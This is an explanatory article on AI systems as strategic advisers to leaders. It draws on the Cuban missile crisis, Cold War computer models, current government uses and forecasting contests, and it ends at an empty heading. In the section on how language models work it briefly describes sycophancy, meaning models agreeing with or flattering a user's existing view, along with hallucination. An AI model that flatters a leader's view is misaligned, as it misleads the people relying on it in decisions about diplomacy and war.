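# AI as a strategic adviser to heads of government on diplomacy and war

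## What does a strategic adviser do, and what would an AI adviser be?

A strategic adviser helps a head of government decide what to seek from other states, when to negotiate and when to use force. Ministers, generals, intelligence chiefs and personal aides have done this work. Leaders usually have several advisers at once, who often disagree. An AI adviser is an AI system that gives forecasts, options or recommendations to a leader or close staff, who still make the decision. The person who receives the advice and makes the decision is called the principal.

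Governments tried to get strategic help from computers long before today's AI. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, make the idea far more practical because they can read many documents and write a usable memorandum about them. How good such advice could become is debatable. One view, the stated-objectives limit, is that an adviser serves the objectives a leader states, so the advice can be no better than the leader's ability to state them. This claim is hard to assess without first understanding what advice consists of.

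### The parts of advice, in October 1962

Advice in a crisis has roughly six parts: describing the situation, working out what the other side wants, forecasting what would follow from each possible move, thinking up the moves, weighing them against the leader's aims, and recommending one. The parts overlap and rarely come in that order. They are unusually easy to see in the Cuban missile crisis because President John F. Kennedy taped his advisers. According to Welch and Blight's *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, nobody else in the room knew he was recording, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general.

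On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October, kept the news secret while his advisers argued, and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. The advisers first met as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, on 23 October (Zelikow and May, *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council*), though historians also use the name for the earlier meetings.

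General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, was the first to describe the situation. On the evening of 16 October, in the meeting transcribed in the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996), he reported three launch sites, missiles with a range of about 1,100 miles, and full readiness within two weeks. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, kept asking how anyone knew what a given Soviet missile could do. Carter cited test firings and matching dimensions, then admitted he would have to fetch the analysts. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record that four days later the CIA reported sixteen missiles that could fire about eighteen hours after an order, while its director, John McCone, conceded that nobody knew whether the nuclear warheads had arrived.

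Kennedy's advisers did worse at explaining Soviet motives. Kennedy repeatedly asked why Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had put missiles in Cuba. His advisers suggested that Khrushchev was short of long-range missiles, that he planned to trade Cuba for Berlin, and that he was preparing a surprise for his expected visit to the United Nations in November. That morning, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had passed on McCone's idea that Khrushchev wanted Americans to learn what living next to enemy missiles was like (JFK Library, 1996, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*). When Kennedy remarked in the evening that it was as if the United States had started putting such missiles in Turkey, one of his advisers told him that it had. The next day, his counsel Theodore Sorensen wrote in a summary of the discussion that the Soviet purpose was "not understood" (Sorensen, 1962, *Summary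 of Agreed Facts and Premises, Possible Courses of Action*).

An adviser needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the government takes a particular action. On the first evening of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had hardly any. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, complained that nobody had properly considered the consequences of an attack, and said he did not know what kind of world they would live in after one. Two days later, in *Memorandum by McCone, October 18*, McCone told the intelligence agencies to analyse the effects of doing nothing, of a blockade, and of four sizes of military action up to invasion. By 20 October they had estimated that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through a blockade. The day before, in a meeting with his military leaders, Kennedy had heard the opposite, that a blockade would "lead right into war"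 (*Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, transcribed by Naftali, Zelikow and May, 2001). Most of the forecasting disputes that week concerned escalation, a move to a more severe level of threat or force. McNamara thought an air strike would kill several thousand Russians and lead almost inevitably to invasion. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the country would have to use force eventually and would lose more by waiting.

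The list of options grew as the advisers talked. At the first meeting of the crisis, nobody proposed the course Kennedy eventually took, a blockade instead of an attack. Rusk opened with two options, a quick strike or a slower build-up of diplomatic pressure. Kennedy split the strike into sizes, and Robert Kennedy added invasion. Taylor mentioned a blockade that morning, but only to accompany bombing. In the evening McNamara proposed one as a way to avoid bombing, combined with permanent surveillance and a nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. He conceded that it did not look very acceptable, "but wait until you work on the others". Sorensen listed four tracks in his summary and noted that no others had yet occurred to anybody.

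Weighing the options required judgment as well as photographs and forecasts. Judgment here means deciding how much each possible result matters, as distinct from predicting which result will occur. Bundy asked how far the missiles changed the strategic balance. The Chiefs' answer was "substantially" and McNamara's was "not at all", yet McNamara still thought the government had to act, because Kennedy had publicly promised to. Kennedy exercised judgment on 20 October when he said he could live with Soviet bombers in Cuba but not with the missiles. He ordered strike plans limited to missiles and missile sites, although Taylor kept asking to include the aircraft. His advisers also wanted different outcomes. Rusk wanted the missiles gone and was not, for the moment, seeking the fall of Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader. Robert Kennedy spoke of a last chance to destroy Castro along with the missiles.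 Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted the threat ended without casualties.

The recommendations came last, and they changed. In *Theodore Sorensen's memorandum* of 18 October, Rusk favours a limited air strike and McNamara a fuller one. By 20 October both were arguing for the blockade, against Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs. Kennedy had said on the first morning that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles, but four days later he chose the blockade and kept a strike in preparation. He may have changed his mind about the consequences or about what he wanted, and the transcripts do not show which. The difference matters for any adviser. The adviser is told the principal's stated objectives, but the principal would judge the result by his or her actual aims, whether or not anybody had put them into words.

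The crisis ended in a bargain. On 27 October the US government publicly agreed to lift the blockade and not attack Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles, and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey, as Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962* (1962) explains. McNamara had told Kennedy a week earlier that he would probably have to make concessions like these.

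### How a language model produces advice

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. They then train it to follow instructions and work through problems by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before the answer.

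To get advice, a staff member writes a prompt containing the question, some instructions, what the leader wants, and the relevant documents. Software can also search an archive and add relevant passages to the prompt. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, so that it can search, calculate or call other programs before it answers. If such a system had existed in 1962, an aide could have given it Carter's briefing and Khrushchev's messages and asked for a memorandum covering all six parts of advice. The model would have drawn on the text it was given and whatever patterns it had learned in training.

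A model can therefore state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, which engineers call hallucination. It can also only guess at an aim that nobody wrote down, using the documents or what leaders in such positions usually want. Staff or the model can narrow this gap by elicitation, which means finding out the principal's aims through questions, choices between examples or past decisions. Elicitation may still not capture a leader's tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Models also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user or flattering the user's existing view, because part of their training rewards answers that people like.

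### Advising, supporting and deciding

Decision support covers any tool that helps a person decide by organising information, forecasting results or comparing options, such as the map of missile ranges that Carter showed Kennedy. An AI adviser is a form of decision support that can also recommend a course of action. Delegation means letting the adviser, human or machine, make the decision. The 1962 advisers worried a good deal about delegation on the Soviet side. One of Sorensen's open questions was whether Moscow could, or would, stop its missile commanders from firing once American aircraft attacked them. On the American side, Kennedy suggested telling Turkey and Italy not to fire their missiles even if attacked.

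In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) presented a group of technology and regional experts with a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to check its advice with the human specialists at the table. Bundy had treated Carter in much the same way. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect leaders to be reluctant to hand over the final decision. That seems right, but a leader who formally makes the decision can still leave it to the AI in practice, most obviously through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

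### Two Cold War predecessors

In 1979 the US Defense Department asked for a new approach to analyzing nuclear strategy because it considered existing analysis shallow. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the government, responded with an automated war game. Such games are a type of crisis simulation, in which people or AI systems play governments in an invented confrontation. Games played by human teams were slow, and nobody could rerun one to see what had made the difference. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) describes machine players whose reasons for acting were explicit and repeatable, so analysts could argue about them.

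*The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) set out the design of a war game played by computer programs. A Red Agent stood for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States, and a Scenario Agent for every other country, while another program computed the results of combat. The agents followed written rules of thumb. Before choosing a war plan, Red ran a smaller game inside the main one to predict Blue's reply, using a model of Blue that could be wrong. Davis and Winnefeld saw this as a strength, because real leaders make such mistakes and wars escalate through them. Because nobody knew how Soviet leaders would really behave, analysts could swap in different versions of Red ("Ivan 1" or "Ivan 2") and Blue ("Sam 1" or "Sam 2").

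The programme was meant to test war plans and forces under many assumptions for Pentagon planners. Advising a president during a crisis was never its stated purpose. Davis and Winnefeld judged the method feasible and powerful in 1983, but they ran the programme and relied on illustrative experiments with an interim system. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) reported "very challenging issues" in learning to combine humans and machines. *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)* (Davis and Howe, 1990) describes a successor that also modelled the decisions of theatre commanders.

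The Soviet system came much closer to the leadership. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. The best account is an American report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), which reconstructs the model from intelligence reports and calls it VRYAN, though most writers use RYAN. The model held some 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, which about 200 employees kept up to date. It scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. The Soviet Union was considered safe at 60 and had a comfortable margin at 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 it had fallen to 45.

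Reports are said to have gone once a month to the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party. From 1981 the KGB also ran a worldwide watch for signs of attack. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes the KGB's catalogue, which eventually listed 292 indicators, including some in the White House parking lot.

No attack was coming. The arithmetic may have been sound, but the model measured strength, and its builders had assumed, before entering any data, that the United States might strike if it had decisive superiority. How much harm this did is uncertain. The advisory board thought the Soviet leaders' fear was real, and suspected that a numerical model appealed to them because most had trained as engineers. But it could not tell how much the scores influenced their thinking, and it found no evidence linking the scores to military plans. In *¿Un ataque con misiles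 nucleares?*, Colom Piella (2024) calls the common belief that RYAN played a central part in the nuclear scare of November 1983 "probably wrong".

American analysts had erred the other way, writing confidently in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The board wanted future estimates to set out several interpretations of the evidence and rate each on both how likely it was to be true and how much the country stood to lose by wrongly dismissing it. A leader could then prepare for an unlikely interpretation if ignoring it would be disastrous.

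### The Presidential Model

The most explicit recent proposal for an AI adviser to a head of government comes from Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, imagines Kennedy consulting an AI model after hearing from ExComm, his advisory group during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He was answering the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who had pictured a "TrumpGPT" that would carry the president's preferences down to every official in the executive branch. DiNapoli's Presidential Model would instead carry information up to the president. He expects one to appear because company executives and federal employees already use such tools, and a president without one would fall behind both. This is a fair argument that presidents will use AI advice, but it has no bearing on whether the advice will be good.

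DiNapoli's design is a hub with spokes. The president sees only the hub, and separate agents behind it each draw on classified and unclassified data. Developers could arrange the agents by department, with one each for State, Defense and Treasury, or by function, with agents for briefings, legal analysis, meeting preparation and red teaming (attacking a plan to find its weaknesses). DiNapoli does not choose between the two arrangements or specify the engineering.

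He prefers several agents to one, mainly for safety. If the briefing agent hallucinates a fact about an adversary, and each agent keeps its own index of data, the error may never reach the others. He also thinks a system is easier to oversee and audit when each agent has a known job. Both are good reasons, but he does not discuss a drawback of keeping the agents separate. An agent that never receives another agent's false claim cannot repeat it, but cannot challenge it either, and the hub may still pass the claim to the president. Bundy could cross-examine Carter because he had heard the briefing.

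Better data handling would not have corrected every misjudgment in 1962. DiNapoli points out that the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, and he believes AI would have improved the intelligence. It might have if the clues were already in the files, but a model with only the CIA's own figures would probably have repeated them.

DiNapoli assumes that the model adds to the president's other advice, and he leaves open whether the Constitution would let a president defer to it. The functions he lists cover the describing and testing parts of advice fairly well, but none of his four agents has the job of finding out what the president wants.

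## How do governments use AI for strategy now?

Governments already use AI for much of the work behind strategy, though mostly below the level of the head of government. Diplomats use it to draft, analysts to sift intelligence and military staffs to plan. There tends to be less public evidence about uses closer to a leader's own decisions. Ministries readily announce routine tools, such as one that answers emails about lost passports, but governments almost never publish a leader's chatbot queries before military action.

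### Drafting and summarising in foreign ministries

In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025), a former diplomat, reports that diplomats use AI every day to write speeches, prepare briefings, translate and summarise. Slunkin adds that they use it to study the people they will negotiate with and to test their own arguments, and that many have had to teach themselves to use it. In 2023 Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for an international meeting in Spain and compared them with those his department had sent him. He said the two were "close enough to be scary".

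Some ministries have built or bought their own tools. At Britain's Foreign Office a language model drafts replies to routine consular emails, and officers approve or edit them. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, "Victoria Shi", in 2024 to deliver statements on consular matters. IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026) covers the department's account of how it developed its chatbot, StateChat, and extended it across diplomatic posts.

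This kind of work can affect strategy, because a minister who reads only the summary will not consider what it left out. But nobody in these cases asked the AI what their country should want or do. Slunkin illustrates strategic advice with a fictional crisis in July 2028, in which a State Department system called "Morpheus" gives the secretary of state a risk assessment and a set of responses within minutes of a Chinese blockade.

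### Intelligence analysis

American agencies have gone further and run commercial language models on secret material. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude was in use throughout the government's classified networks and at the national nuclear laboratories. Anthropic also said that Claude analysed intelligence for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon cancelled the two-year, $200 million prototype contract in early 2026 because Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours and planned to phase Claude out over six months.

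In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. A White House fact sheet published the following month, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions the agreements but does not name the companies or the systems' tasks.

One reported mistake suggests that AI could influence decisions about using force even when nobody asks it for strategic advice. In a letter to President Donald Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) describe an intelligence report from earlier that year alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The letter comes from Trump's political opponents and relies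 on press reports, so some details may be wrong. If the account is right, the people preparing the interception had what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. The sort of question McGeorge Bundy kept asking in 1962, how anyone knew what a given missile could do, would have exposed the error.

### The June 2026 directive

Current American policy comes from a National Security Presidential Memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026, replacing a Biden administration memorandum, NSM-25. The new memorandum requires defence and intelligence agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, build high-security computing centres to run them, and ensure that the systems they field are robust and controllable. The secretary of war must update the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, and agencies must review their main guidance every year.

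Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify, without prior approval, a system that American forces depend on. The White House complains of "dangerous single-vendor dependencies", and officials probably had the dispute over Claude in mind, though they do not mention Anthropic here.

The fact sheet names soldiers and intelligence professionals as the users of AI. Commanders, directors and agency heads stay accountable for how their organisations use it, in a chain of command that runs from the president down. The fact sheet lists no rule about the president's own use of AI advice. A president could consult any chatbot on a phone, and would have to write any rule governing that use.

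### Military operations

Military staffs use AI to follow events and prepare plans. NATO's main system for this is Maven, software from the American company Palantir that combines an armed force's data and helps staff interpret it. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that Maven had reached full operational capability, meaning it was complete and ready for regular use. About 550 people had used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The headquarters that run the alliance's operations used it to improve their awareness of the situation and their decision cycle, the time and steps between learning something and acting on it.

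In the essay, the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith argues that AI can also influence how people interpret their purposes and which alternatives they think of. That may well be true, but the Maven exercises are not much evidence for it, because the improvements NATO reported were in awareness and the decision cycle.

American media reported that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Similar reports followed about preparations for another US operation that year, against Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's late supreme leader. Desmarais asked outside experts what Claude might have done. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, believes it did "more mundane tasks", such as collecting or analysing satellite images, and that people then interpreted the results and acted.

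According to Verdi, Claude supported the operations but had no part in the strategy behind them. This is plausible and fits Anthropic's description of Claude as a tool for intelligence analysis. But Verdi and everyone else Desmarais interviewed were judging from outside. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that a chatbot session, unlike a missile, can't be seen. She thinks the US military is still in a "trial phase" with these systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, was surprised that the military had deployed them at all, given how often language models produce false or unreliable output.

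Operations and strategy also aren't fully separate. Deciding whether to seize Maduro was strategic and finding him was operational, but a president is more likely to order a raid if the staff say it will work. A tool that improves the staff's plans, or only their confidence, can therefore influence the strategic decision too. Verdi called both operations "seemingly very effective" and expects the military to keep using such models for that reason. But outsiders can infer little from a raid's success about how much Claude contributed, and nothing about whether the raid was a good idea.

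Very little is known about how China uses AI for strategy. Verdi and Khlaaf told Desmarais that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military in any way, and Verdi added that the Chinese are "very concerned about keeping that technology under control". The lack of public information is weak evidence that China has not done so, because its government publishes so little. Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab says in WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* that the United States publishes everything and its adversaries do not. The available record is mostly American, which may reflect American openness as much as an American lead.

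### Advice to commanders

The clearest account of senior officers taking advice from an AI system is in War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College, which trains officers for high command. It describes a wargame in which 23 two-star generals, on a course for commanders of land forces, had to allocate resources for a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. They had the help of an "artificial-intelligence-enabled strategic advisor", or AIeSA.

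One user asked the system how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective, in a column with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The system estimated about six hours and suggested several ways to make the move easier. A Marine Corps officer then proposed a change to the plan. In a separate test, the system monitored a War College seminar for 41 hours. When the instructor asked for the three main lessons of one class, it quickly gave an answer based partly on the students' comments. The instructor then noticed that it had missed two principles and that another needed clarifying.

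Despite the system's name, the question about the battalion is a staff calculation and has little to do with strategy. The article also promises advice on harder matters, such as whether stationing troops near an adversary's border would cause escalation, but gives no example. William Barry, who spent ten years developing the system, wrote the article with a War College colleague. They did not compare the generals' plans with those of a group working without the system. Their account is decent evidence that generals will ask such a system questions and act on the answers, but whether the plans got better is unknown. The system is also from 2024, and language models have improved a lot since then.

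The article's better argument is about how little planners have to work with now. In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, six planners at the US Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa had to work out how to position forces along NATO's eastern flank. Their commanding general wanted to reassure allies and deter Russia, and both aims are hard to measure. The planners had little time and no chance to consult outside experts, and sometimes they had only a map and what they already knew. Their first recommendations were often a "best guess". Even a less than brilliant AI adviser could help a small, tired group of mid-ranking officers, as long as they could tell when it was wrong.

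### Tools for negotiators

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funds work on diplomacy at the Futures Lab of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The lab has experimented with ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek on questions of war and peace, and has tested how readily different models recommend force. WBHM, a public radio station in Alabama, has the fullest account of this work.

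Its most practical product is Strategic Headwinds, an interactive program meant to help shape negotiations to end the war in Ukraine. Researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles describing each side's negotiating position. The program looks for areas where the two sides might agree. This is closer to strategy than anything in the War College account, because it concerns what each government might accept. However, the program can only use positions that governments have made public, and negotiators often conceal what they would settle for. In October 1962, a program that relied on public statements could not have revealed that Kennedy was willing to give up the missiles in Turkey.

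There is no report that negotiators on either side have used Strategic Headwinds. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the lab, says that the use of AI in foreign-policy decisions is still at an early stage. He says that when the researchers asked one system about "deterrence in the Arctic", it interpreted deterrence as law enforcement and discussed arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. The lab was then testing models of the GPT-4o generation, and current models are much less likely to make that mistake. Jensen's remedy was to train the systems on treaties and diplomatic cables so that they would learn what diplomats mean by such words.

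Britain is also working on using AI to plan negotiation scenarios, and researchers in Iran are looking into AI for diplomacy. WBHM gives no details of either effort.

### Heads of government

Several leaders have said they use AI, usually for modest tasks. Slunkin reports that Akylbek Japarov, then prime minister of Kyrgyzstan, admitted in 2023 that an AI model had written much of a speech he had just given. A year later, Kazakhstan's prime minister, Oljas Bektenov, watched a demonstration of a system that writes the minutes of cabinet meetings and assigns the follow-up tasks.

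As Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, or whether to think the complete opposite. In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The plan covered government policy in general and is not evidence that the system has advised anyone on diplomacy or war.

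The best-documented case is a domestic legal dispute in South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* reported that President Lee Jae Myung told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in April 2026 that he frequently used Google's Gemini. In October, Lee's opponents objected when the head of a new agency for investigating serious crimes attended a cabinet meeting, because the agency might have to investigate the president or his government. Lee replied with a post on X headed "I asked Gemini". *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that, according to Gemini's answer, the objection contradicted the law, which places the agency under the president's authority. Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got answers they liked better. One asked whether attending cabinet meetings could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality,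 and the answer was that it could. Another, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

Both answers may have been correct. A law can put an agency under the president while its chief's presence in cabinet still makes people doubt its independence. The politicians disagreed about which of these points mattered more, and each side had asked only about its own. Lee said afterwards that he had already known the answer and cited Gemini to show that his critics were wrong on basic facts. His spokesman said that Lee had checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. If so, Lee was using Gemini to defend a view he already held.

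The dispute led Aju Press, a Korean news outlet, to ask Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, whether a president can consult an "AI oracle". *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026) contains her full answers. She does not think there is a simple way to check that a leader is using AI well, and would rather rely on institutions that hold the leader to account. In her academic work she sometimes tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, but she warns that anyone using AI for national security must also think about cybersecurity and espionage. A head of government could not safely put a secret question to several foreign models, because each one is another place where the question could leak.

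Trump is the only leader whom press reports connect with AI advice about using force. TIME magazine reported on 1 October 2026 that Elon Musk had held a "clandestine meeting" with Trump in the Oval Office in December 2025, where Trump spent hours asking Grok, Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*). Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. According to an unnamed official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the next month, and crowds celebrated. Officials said that afterwards he thought Grok was "ingenious".

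Trump has confirmed very little. When reporters asked him in September 2026 whether he used AI, he said "I use AI. Yes, I do", but when they asked how, he said he didn't want to tell them (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). In their October letter, the House Democrats told him that his prompts and the chatbots' answers were presidential records that he must preserve by law, and asked for a briefing by 11 November. A White House official replied only that the White House preserves all the records the law requires, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*.

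The Democrats' letter treats the conversation as part of how Trump came to attack Venezuela, but the Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. The only source for the conversation itself is one anonymous witness, and TIME's passage does not say what else Trump asked or what his human advisers had told him.

If the report is accurate, Trump asked for a conditional forecast, which is only one part of advice. He asked about one consequence of the capture, but not who would govern Venezuela afterwards, how its army and allies would respond, or whether removing Maduro was worth the risk. Nothing in the report suggests that Grok raised these matters unprompted. The forecast was also easy, since almost any adviser would have predicted that many people would celebrate the fall of such an unpopular ruler.

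## How well do AI systems forecast and plan, and how can anyone tell?

Forecasts are the easiest part of advice to check, because the event either happens or it doesn't. Grok's reported forecast about Maduro's capture came true, but one easy forecast is poor evidence of skill. Researchers get better evidence by asking AI systems and people many questions before anyone knows the answers, then scoring their forecasts afterwards. Plans are harder to score, and for whole strategies it may be impossible.

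### How a forecasting contest works

Most AI entrants are bots, meaning language models connected to software that finds information and submits forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs some simple ones. Their software searches the news and gives the model the question, a summary of the news and about 30 lines of instructions. The model writes down how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, describes one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to, and gives a probability. The software repeats this five times and combines the answers. Companies and hobbyists enter more elaborate bots.

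"Will the US attack Iran?" is a typical question from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and bots with about fifty questions, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of people put the chance at 60% and a team of bots put it at 66%. Metaculus has a head-to-head score for comparing two teams:

bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ people's probability)

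Here ln is the natural logarithm, and each probability is the one the team gave to what happened. If the United States attacks, the bots score 100 × ln(0.66 ÷ 0.60), or about +9.5. If it doesn't, the teams had given that outcome 34% and 40%, so the bots score about −16. The rule penalizes overconfidence heavily, and bots that said 99% and were wrong would score about −369.

### Results in 2026

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is the difference between forecasting 60% and 59.8% for an event that happened. The gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935, so two equally good teams would usually differ by more). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, roughly the difference between 60% and 49%, and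 had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026.

The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so a leader's staff could not get the best results by averaging whatever systems they had.

Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup. In the spring, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In September AI systems took the top two places, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Cup had only fifty questions, so luck could have affected the rankings a lot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls recent tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though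 he works with Preseen and has reason to promote the results.

He thinks bots do well because they can be thorough. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It can also base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. He expected models' lack of tacit knowledge to hold them back more than it has.

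The other main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, identified "superforecasters", or unusually good forecasters, in his earlier research. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for an ordinary person and a little over 61 for a language model with no special tuning.

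A perfect forecaster would score 100 on this scale, and one who always said 50% would score 50. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't would score 68.9. This is much better than guessing, but a leader who relied on such forecasts would still often be surprised.

The comparison may not be exact, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Some questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten that price. A bot could therefore do quite well by copying it, but copying would not help with a secret question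 that has no market. The superforecasters had not demonstrably beaten the price either.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim more directly. The company, which sells the work of superforecasters, says language models have not matched them in its client projects, though it concedes the sample is small. It also cites professional forecasters' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead has almost disappeared since mid-2025.

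The best forecasting bots are probably about as good as the best human forecasters at short-term questions with clear answers. A leader who types a question into an ordinary chatbot is not consulting one of these bots. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models are only about six months behind, so this difference may not matter for long.

### Other governments, and "what if" questions

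Leaders need forecasts about other governments, but the forecasting contests mix these with questions about car deliveries, petrol prices and the weather. Good evidence on geopolitical questions alone is scarce. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) mentions several narrower tests, including one on predicting UN Security Council votes and one on events in the Middle East. These are useful, but they don't show how the best current bots compare with the best people on geopolitical questions.

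The accuracy of AI forecasts may vary by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested models on events after their training data ended and found that recent news improved their forecasts in some subjects and made them worse in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or the latest reports, or shifted the meaning of a term in the question. Newer models may have improved, but these errors would be especially serious in an adviser during a crisis, when rumours are common.

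Scores can also be too high because a model has already seen the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 questions, some of them geopolitical. On 27.1% of the questions, all three models were right and more than 95% sure. The paper treats these questions as likely leaks, though some may just have been easy.

Advisers also need conditional, or "what if", forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year ago, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but they would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

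Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an AI adviser predicts that war is likely if the president orders a blockade. Presidents mostly order blockades in severe crises, when war is already likely, so the prediction could be right even if a blockade makes war less likely. The president needs to know what the blockade itself would cause. An AI system could try to estimate this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in whether there is a blockade. At least one company does something like this, but according to Alexander, nobody has studied how well it works.

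Causal forecasting, which means predicting what difference a decision would make, is hard to study because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts might be similar in both.

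### Picking winners and carrying out a plan

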